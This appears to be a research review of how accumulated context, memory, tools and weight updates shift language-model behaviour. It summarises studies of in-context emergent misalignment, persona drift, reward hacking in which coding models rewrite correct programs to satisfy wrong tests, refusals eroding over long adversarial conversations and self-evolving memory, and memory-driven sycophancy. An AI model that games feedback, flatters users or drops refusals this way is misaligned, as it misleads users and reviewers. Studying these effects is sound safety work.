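Emergent misalignment occurs when a model picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it in models trained on such behaviour, and in 2025 Afonin and colleagues showed that examples in the context could also cause it. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's team explained the effect as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. Telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

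Liu and colleagues then tested which aspect of the context matters. They gave models eight examples of an assistant recommending reckless investments, followed by one of 64 questions, many of them unrelated to money. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and a coherent answer that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. For comparison, they also gave the models the same bad advice in the form of documents to consult.

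| Model | Misaligned after examples | Misaligned after documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |

Several findings support the Gemini result. It appeared with all ten sets of examples, and reckless advice about extreme sports produced almost the same rate, 32.3%. On 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, the rate after the financial examples was still 28.6%. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. People who labelled a sample of answers without knowing their origin found slightly more misalignment than the AI judge did. The zeros in the table are less certain, because a model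 that misbehaves 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing no bad answers in 32 attempts.

The comparison with documents suggests that reading bad advice is fairly harmless if the model treats it as information. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue in the same manner as the documents, 54% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. The same request with safe advice of equal length produced no misaligned answers. So the effect needs both bad behaviour and a cue to continue it. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this pattern. A deployed assistant can receive such a cue by accident, for example when software replays its past answers as examples to follow.

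With one set of financial examples, Gemini's rate was about 40% after two, four or eight examples, but fell to 9% after 32 and 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. A simple accumulation of evidence would not produce this decline. However, the researchers varied the number of examples with only this set, so the result may be specific to those examples.

Even harmless examples can make a model's answers less aligned. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, written as first-person questions and answers. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as Hitler. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes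 and birds had almost no such effect, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that the facts must point to a character the model already knows well from training. A control experiment in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports this, as neutral facts of the same length had a smaller effect than facts about the person.

The models' responses suggest that much of this is role-play. When a reader tried to reproduce the experiment, Llama wrote that the questions looked like an attempt to piece together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that models infer that the user wants them to play a character. This makes the result less alarming as evidence about a model's lasting dispositions, but a user who asked an ordinary question would still get the character's advice. The behaviour can also be hard to detect.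 When only the facts about Hitler had a formatting marker, Llama answered as Hitler mainly when the new question had the marker too, so a test without the marker would have found a fairly normal assistant.

### Revising until the score improves

In these experiments the researchers wrote the context in advance. A working agent produces much of its own context by acting, seeing what happens and trying again. Suppose the freelance designer asks an assistant to write posts that attract more replies. The assistant writes a post *aₜ*, software reports the number of replies *fₜ*, and both join the context:

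cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, fₜ)

The assistant can see this record when it drafts the next post. If a slightly rude post got the most replies, the next one may be ruder, and after several rounds the account could be insulting the designer's clients. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. When it arises through a loop like this, while the model's weights stay fixed, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues.

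Chen and colleagues measured the side effects of such a loop in programming. A model writes a program, and software runs it on a set of tests and shows the model one test it failed. The model then revises the program, and this repeats for up to eight turns. Separate tests, hidden from the model, check whether the program is correct. In 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected results of two visible tests, so that a correct program would fail both.

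All six models tested ended up with fewer correct programs than they started with. For most, the largest drop came at the first revision, when a model changed a working program to satisfy a wrong test. GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last and to repair the program when a correct test came up, so its success rate went up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse, although it improved from turn to turn when the tests were correct.

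Few of the bad revisions were crude tricks such as hard-coding the expected result. Most models reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong test made sense in 40% to 70% of their bad revisions. "Hacking" is a harsh word for this, since programmers usually want a model to take failed tests seriously. But it's more worrying than hard-coding in one respect, because a plausible program that solves a different problem is harder for a reviewer to spot.

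The coding results show that capable models can abandon correct work under pressure from a score. They don't predict how quickly an assistant that seeks engagement would become rude. These tests gave false information, whereas the reply counts in the designer's case would be accurate but omit most of what the designer cares about.

How strongly a model reacts to such pressure depends on its earlier training. When Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 8B to improve its programs using feedback, the number of hacking revisions they found rose from 229 to 855. When the training also included cases with wrong tests, the number was 85. The model did slightly worse on new problems, which the researchers attribute to its greater caution about accepting feedback.

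### What changes in a long conversation

Safety tests often consist of a single harmful request, but a user can ask again after a refusal. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models in conversations of about 100 messages. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, related to either specialised medical advice or weapons. A separate safety classifier labelled every reply. They also ran short conversations, in which they generated two continuations of each message and followed every branch. For the long conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request.

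| Model and request | Safe first replies | Safe sixth replies | Safe 51st replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happened within the first six replies. The simulated user's messages tended to become less explicitly harmful later in the conversations, yet the models' replies kept getting worse. This suggests that earlier requests and concessions still had an effect, although a mild follow-up question can serve the same harmful goal as a blunt one. The user's persistence, the length of the conversation and the model's concessions increased together, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline.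 The percentages are also poor estimates of how often models fail in general, because the experiment used two requests and no human checked the classifier's labels.

*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of much shorter medical conversations, found that the change need not be steady. In its simulated conversations, people said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of 4,000 first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second reply were safe again at the third. Among conversations that had begun safely, the share with an unsafe second reply ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on what the user asked next. This suggests that a conversation's content matters at least as much as its length.

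Ordinary discussion and reading can also change a model's answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question before and after a task such as debating or reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Reading long political texts had less effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally towards the view in the text.

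The debate figures should be read with care. For the safety questions, the researchers chose requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so at least one had room to change its position. A change could also make a model safer, because Claude often refused such requests and could persuade its opponent that they were harmful. A model may also answer the same question differently by chance, so the smallest changes, such as GPT-5's 1.7% after doing its own research, are hard to interpret.

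Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their new positions, for instance by giving them tools whose use implied a view. After the debates, GPT-5's choice of action changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%. This was less often than GPT-5's stated position changed, but more often than Claude's did. In longer persuasion sessions, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. A developer who checks only a model's stated positions could therefore miss some of the change in its actions.

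The researchers tried to find which sentences in the political texts were responsible for the change by removing up to 200 of those closest to the survey topic. This had no consistent effect on the size of the change. The overall slant of a text may matter more than any particular fact in it, in which case filtering out individual bad sentences would not help much.

Other studies track the character that a model presents. Developers train models to behave as helpful assistants, and researchers call a gradual departure from that role "persona drift". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They compared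 the activations of three open models playing 275 roles with those of the same models acting as ordinary assistants. The difference gave them a scale for how assistant-like a model was at any moment.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. During coding and writing help, the models stayed close to the assistant role. They moved much further from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. In a separate test, models that had moved away from the role in one reply were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, as a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

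The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the scale, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. A practical request may therefore bring a drifting model back to its usual role. The decline that Salmani and Lewis found may have lasted because their simulated user never dropped the harmful goal and the model's earlier concessions stayed in the conversation.

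These studies can't show how often real users encounter such changes. Simulated users don't get bored, stop to sleep or notice that an answer is strange, and the researchers chose topics likely to cause trouble. Real people may also behave in ways that a simulation leaves out, especially when distressed. Closing the conversation empties *c* and ends the effect, unless the product has saved part of *c* for next time.

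## Experiments on agents that carry memory, tools and skills between tasks

An agent that learns between tasks works in a loop. It does a task, such as answering a customer's complaint, and receives feedback. It then distils the episode into a short lesson and adds the lesson to its memory *m*. When a new task *x* arrives, a retrieval step *R* loads the entries that look relevant into the context *c*:

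c = [x; R(x, m)]

In these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed, and the agent carries stored entries from one task to the next. An entry may be a note about what worked, a program that the agent wrote and can run again (a tool), or a written procedure (a skill).

### How much agents gain from saved lessons

*Learning on the Job*, which reported the improvement in Mistral Large described earlier, ran this loop on 97 banking tasks. In each task a simulated customer makes a request, and the agent has to find the bank's rules among roughly 700 documents and leave the database in the correct state. The agent went through the set four times. After each attempt it learned whether it had succeeded, and in one condition it also saw the correct actions after a failure. It saved each lesson as a "when this happens, do that" rule. The comparison agent could search the same documents but kept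 nothing between attempts.

| Model | Memory | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from pass or fail only | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large | Built by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Built by Mistral Large | 31.4% |

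These are large gains from a few lines of text, and the stronger model benefited too. But the gains were on tasks that some agent had already attempted. Late in the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet Mistral with corrections solved only 9 of the 97 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without memory. By the fourth round it solved 23. The feedback was also always correct, unlike feedback from real customers. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

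Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, tested whether a correction carries over to a new case. A user corrects an agent's work on one company, for instance by asking for a currency symbol next to every amount. In a later session the agent works on another company, and a judge checks whether it applies the correction. Across 71 scenarios, an agent without memory scored 10%. Pasting in relevant passages from old transcripts raised the score to 55%. The researchers' best system rewrites corrections as short commands and loads each one at the step where it applies. It scored 95%, with a range of 93% to 97% across six models.

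The same team built the test and the winning system, so the 95% score is probably inflated. The failures of the simpler versions are more informative. In one scenario where the old correction should not have affected the new case, the agent without memory scored 100%, the version that pasted in old passages scored 40%, and three more elaborate versions scored 0%. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each command. This didn't help and sometimes slightly reduced compliance, because a model that sees the reason may decide that the command doesn't apply, which is only an advantage when the command is wrong.

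### Less refusal after harmless work

Both studies measured whether agents did what their users wanted. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating improvement on such measures as evidence of safety, which needs to be measured separately. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made some of the first safety measurements for self-evolving agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own learning changes it in unintended and harmful ways, and they looked for it in memory, tools, workflow (the order in which an agent's steps run) and the model's weights.

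In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. None of the problems asked for malware. The agent was then given 160 requests for malicious code, with those strategies in its context. It refused 54.4% of them, compared with 99.4% before it had any memory. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

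A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so this result alone doesn't show that the strategies were responsible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up memories from harmless web tasks and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with harmless detail in the instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out.

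| Model | Before learning | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Most of the change came from the content of the memories, and the extra length had little effect. Claude's five-point rise is weak evidence on its own, but harmful behaviour increased in all seven models on all three tests, including simulated household work, when the researchers repeated the comparison with a memory prepared in advance.

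Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories were ordinary procedures, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or actions that are dangerous only in the wrong setting, such as lighting a flame. They all showed how to complete a task without showing when to decline one. Loading more of these memories at once made the agents less safe, although the memories were individually harmless. Safety fell early, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

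Real agents also receive harmful requests, so the researchers added 50 to the stream. When the memory recorded the agent carrying out these requests, its later behaviour got worse. When the memory recorded refusals, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues tried a milder remedy, a line telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that agents followed corrections best when these were phrased as commands, which suggests that a line meant to help agents resist bad lessons may also make them ignore good ones.

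Later work has looked for the same effect elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reran the memory and tool tests with and without evolved memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave models a memory constructed to look like the result of earlier drift. The models gave substantially fewer unsafe answers when the researchers removed this memory. Unsafe answers remained a problem when the researchers used A-MEM, a more realistic system that organises its own notes.

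### How a true pattern becomes a bad rule

Memory can also cause an agent to make mistakes when nobody has made a harmful request. Shao and colleagues use the example of a customer-service agent that learns to give refunds. Suppose the agent has accurate records of 100 conversations, in which 18 of the 20 customers who got a refund left a high rating (90%), compared with 48 of the 80 who didn't (60%). If the agent chooses the action with the best record, it will offer a refund even to a customer who only asks when a parcel will arrive.

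The 20 original refunds may have gone to people whose goods arrived broken, but the lesson doesn't include that condition. The ratings also don't reflect what refunds cost the shop. If a refund costs €50 and raises the chance of a high rating by 0.3, it is worth giving only if a high rating is worth more than €167. Customers like getting their money back, so even unnecessary refunds can add successes to the agent's memory, making the rule look better the more the agent uses it.

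To test whether such records mislead models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had been rated highly in the history, but the new patient had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the patient and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose the action with the best record over the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of cases, GPT-5 least often and Gemini most often. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer. Telling the models to treat the histories as references reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

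The researchers designed these histories so that the harmful shortcut had the best ratings. The result shows that strong models will follow a misleading record, but it provides little evidence of how often a real service desk produces one.

In a separate run, the memory grew through use. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. With only ten test requests, one changed answer moves the measured rate by ten percentage points, and the model was already an older one. Still, the run shows how a single conversation can change later behaviour, and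 a test at round 50 would have missed the problem.

### Tools, workflows and self-training

A saved tool keeps the assumptions the agent made when writing it. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack compressed files for one harmless job. If the program doesn't check where each file will be written, a malicious archive can later overwrite a system file. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks like this, in which the second task needed more care than the first. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, either because the tool was faulty or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of reuse, because a model writing a new program for the second task might have made the same mistake.

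Another example does show a problem specific to reuse. An agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

Agents were even worse at vetting other people's programs. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When the instructions asked it to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%. The models could evidently recognise much of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unless asked.

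An agent can save an unsafe step in a skill with a harmless name. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes pairs of tasks that test for this. In the first task, a request for "monitoring" involves something unsafe. The second is a legitimate monitoring job with similar wording. If the agent saved the unsafe method as its procedure for "monitoring", it will use that method in the second task too.

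In the workflow experiment, software searched for the sequence of steps that gave the best results on programming problems. It settled on asking the model three times and then having another step produce the final answer from the three attempts. On requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This doesn't require the model to have become any less careful. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of refusal and the final step prefers any program to a refusal, all three attempts have to refuse, which happens with probability

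0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This is close to the measured 5.6%, although attempts at the same request are not really independent. Shao and colleagues observed that the final step could favour a detailed, working attack over a harmless simulation, probably because detailed answers are usually better. Adding a safety reminder to that step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

The researchers also tested models that had trained themselves with the Absolute-Zero method, in which a model invents programming problems, attempts them and learns from software that checks its answers. All four models became less safe, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the refund agent. Some of the starting models were base models, which have usually had little safety training, so the declines may differ in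 size for a finished assistant.

Before self-training, a small computer-using agent called SEAgent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it did neither. In an Absolute-Zero model whose safety had also declined, additional safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### Finding the entries that do damage

Unlike weights, memory entries can be taken out one at a time. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, used this to measure how many entries make an agent worse at its work. They split the memories of four systems into single claims and calculated each claim's contribution:

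Δ(a) = average of [score with a − score without a]

The average covers the later tasks for which the original system would load claim *a*. The researchers called a claim harmful if the 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) lay entirely below zero. About 2.5% of claims with no real effect would meet that test by chance. In Mem0, which mainly stores facts, 12% to 13% of claims were harmful, depending on the kind of task. In ACE, which maintains a set of written strategies, the share was 19% to 23%. In SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, which turn experience into skills, it was 26% to 33%.

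"Harmful" here means lower scores on tasks such as database queries, not dangerous behaviour. Some claims relied on information that the agent wouldn't have next time, and others had become outdated or didn't fit the later tasks. A reader checking only whether each claim was true when written would have approved many of them, so readable text helps reviewers only if they can also tell where a lesson applies.

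*MeClear* (2026) shows why removing claims one at a time can also miss some of the harm. Suppose two notes both recommend unnecessary refunds, and the agent scores 0.8 without them but 0.6 with either or both. Deleting either note leaves the score at 0.6, so each note's measured effect is zero. The remedy is to measure what each note adds in different combinations. Whichever note is added first lowers the score by 0.2 and the second changes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each note an effect of −0.1. Agents that save similar lessons many times would be especially prone to this error, so Huang and Ma's rates could be too low.

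Huang and Ma's own remedy is to delay the use of some lessons. An agent can immediately use a fact it finds in a database, such as which column holds order amounts. But if it infers a general rule, such as that pending orders never count as revenue, it does not use the rule until later tasks support it, and contrary evidence can still remove it. With this procedure added, Trace2Skill's score on database tasks rose from 0.158 to 0.224. The procedure needs no extra test runs, but it would not necessarily stop the refund agent, whose later ratings kept supporting the wrong conclusion.

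### Testing during learning

Testing an agent only at the end of a learning period can hide what happened along the way. The agent may improve on recent tasks while losing an earlier ability, and its average score will still look fine. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, therefore tested agents before learning and after each of five opportunities to update their memory or skills. Each time, they copied the agent's saved material and tested the copy on tasks the agent never learned from. They compared the scores with a frozen baseline, which was the same system given the same tasks with learning switched off, to separate the effect of learning from that of easier tasks.

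The tasks involved trading in a partly simulated market. Some sequences repeated one kind of task, some inserted unrelated tasks, and some changed the market so that an earlier rule stopped working. SkillOpt, one of the systems that Huang and Ma had examined, beat the frozen baseline, an agent that had learned nothing, by 0.76 points on new tasks similar to those it had learned from. When the market data came in a different form or the opponents changed, SkillOpt scored 0.27 points below the baseline.

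After unrelated learning, SkillOpt's performance fell in 20.8% of cases, slightly below the 23.6% baseline from ordinary variation between runs. But its losses were larger, averaging 12.7 points in the worst tenth of cases, against 7.5 for the baseline. A developer who looked only at how often performance fell would have judged SkillOpt safe.

None of the methods reliably replaced an outdated rule after the market changed. A few had positive average scores, but no effect was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An agent had at most two new episodes in which to notice the change, so more evidence might have helped. But a deployed assistant may get only two examples before someone relies on the old rule. Lin and colleagues measured trading results, not safety, but the same checkpoint design would work equally well for measuring refusal rates.

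### When the memory is about the user

Saving facts about a user creates a different risk, sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy caused by saved memory from the ordinary kind, in which a model gives way to something the user has just said. For example, a user might mention a mistaken belief in March and ask a neutral question in June, and the assistant might retrieve the belief and shape its answer to fit. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for this with memories that contain strong beliefs, details of the user's identity, or claims to expertise. When a user has claimed expertise, a model may repeat the user's error instead of correcting it.

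Those tests use memories that researchers constructed, whereas Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

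Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The last two columns give estimated changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
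| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Not all of the increase came from information about the user, because some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations with no personal details, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

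*Recalling Too Well* (2026) supports the finding with questions that have correct answers. Across three memory systems and five models, saved memories produced more sycophancy than the original conversations did, and the step that extracts them was a main cause. One plausible reason is that extraction drops the assistant's replies. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a note reading "believes antibiotics cure colds" preserves the mistake without the correction.

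Jain and colleagues also asked students to rate explanations of political topics from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The explanations moved closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Having the conversation history alone did not have this effect. An assistant that gets better at understanding its users may therefore also become more likely to repeat their own views back to them.

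The study's main strength is that its histories came from people's ordinary use. Its weaknesses are that it included few students and only ten conflicts, and relied on an AI judge that agreed with the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time. Reddit's verdict is also an imperfect standard for whether someone was wrong. The result for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the group, shows that a memory profile doesn't have to make a model more agreeable, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Zhao and colleagues found no such exception when they tested seven models on harmful requests, but those models also date from 2025 or earlier.

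Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, because companies don't offer them through the interface researchers use. Instead, they built user profiles with a simple method from earlier research. A product that records its corrections alongside the user's beliefs might behave quite differently.

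## Experiments on changing a model's weights while it is in use

Agents that save notes already learn from their work while their weights stay fixed. Weight updates take more compute and are harder to inspect and undo, but some developers consider them because they doubt that a model can learn everything it needs from notes.

### Can notes replace weight updates?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that written notes can replace changes to a model's weights for most practical purposes. A day's work at one company provides too little data to retrain a model reliably, but it is easy to record in notes. Suppose an assistant can hold 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context and reserves half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it takes 50 days to fill the other half. By then its developer may have released a better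 model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. In this scheme only new releases make the assistant more intelligent, while the notes supply the facts of a particular job. Another essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares this approach to airplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, disagrees about open-ended learning, where new concepts keep building on other new concepts. Byrnes imagines training an LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

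The argument rests on the fact that each new token passes through a fixed number of layers, and the later layers can influence the earlier ones only through the words the model writes. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who already understands matrices. If that understanding takes more successive steps than the model has layers, the model can't understand the textbook or any notes it makes about it. Studying the same book for weeks changes a student's brain, so pages that made no sense in the first week become readable.

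A commenter on the post replied that written reasoning could remove this limit. The model could work out part of what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits its early layers, and continue from there. Developers could train it to do this. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research would require it, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. Byrnes answered that an explanation in the context is just one more page of textbook. At the time, nobody had run the experiment, which would mean training a large model from scratch on filtered data.

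The two sides partly have different tasks in mind. Learning a designer's invoice preferences requires no new concepts, so notes should be enough. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested cases between this and tasks that do require new concepts, comparing eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Two methods only rewrite text. GEPA repeatedly revises a prompt, and ACE maintains a playbook. The others train the weights or compress the context.

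In one test the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites one prompt and leaves the weights fixed, improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent forgetting, because rewriting the prompt can remove earlier lessons. Only SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

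SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers tested the model on facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, which rewards correct answers, learned some of the new facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones. But it got worse at predicting share prices from company filings, where a correct answer is often luck. On that task, SDFT rose from near 50% to about 62% for future years, while both text methods declined.

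The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That is reasonable for the two text methods it tested, which keep a single prompt or playbook always loaded. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a system that can hold more, with a short list of notes and detailed documentation that the agent searches when necessary. None of the tests required a new field of knowledge, so they can't settle Byrnes's claim.

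A developer can also update both the prompt and the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that stores task-specific information in a prompt, which is revised while training slowly changes the weights. The method needed as little as a third of the examples that weight training alone needed, and the resulting model stayed closer to the original. Smaller weight changes may be less likely to erode safety training, though the comparison concerned reasoning tasks.

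### How test-time training works

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the material a user supplies, just before the model answers. A typical version has five steps:

1. Software turns the input, such as a long document or a few solved examples, into training data.
2. The model predicts each token *xᵢ* of the data from the tokens before it, and the software computes the loss L = −Σ log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ, φ), where θ stands for the main weights and φ for an adapter.
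3. The software takes a few gradient steps on the adapter, φ ← φ − η∇L, and leaves θ alone.
4. The model answers using θ and φ together.
5. The software deletes the adapter or keeps it for the next message.

This training needs no human labels, because the text already contains the next token at each step. The choice that matters most for safety comes last, when the software either deletes the adapter or keeps it. A bad lesson can spoil only one answer if the adapter is deleted, but bad lessons can accumulate if it is kept.

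In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied the method to ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to seven examples of a transformation, which the solver must apply to a new grid. They hid one example at a time and trained the adapter to produce its answer from the others. They made more exercises by reordering the examples and by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. A puzzle with four examples has four choices of hidden example, six orders for the other three, and eight rotations and reflections, which gives 192 exercises before any recolouring.

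Training a new adapter for each puzzle raised the score of a model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29% on 80 puzzles. Without the rotations and other transformations, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles, a drop of more than half. With a single adapter shared by all the puzzles, it solved seven fewer than with separate ones, although sharing helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly verbal reasoning tasks. An 8-billion-weight model eventually reached 53% on ARC. All these models had already been trained on artificial puzzles, so the few examples supplied only the last part of the training they needed.

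*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports an average of 51 seconds of test-time training per ARC puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. That delay is tolerable for a hard problem but long for casual conversation.

### What current versions gain

Newer methods prepare the model for this kind of learning in advance. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model trains an adapter on eight attempts at a problem by other models, then answers with only the question in its prompt. During earlier training on about 13,000 mathematics problems, an outer loop adjusted the adapter's starting weights so that a few training steps on such attempts would lead to a better final answer.

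This worked even when all eight attempts were wrong. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the adapted Qwen3-4B solved 69.5%, compared with 32.9% for the best method that put the attempts in the context. However, the same model solved 71.7% when it reasoned for longer without the attempts. Across ten benchmarks, longer reasoning scored about five points higher than the adapted model when every attempt was wrong, but about ten points lower when up to three of the eight were right.

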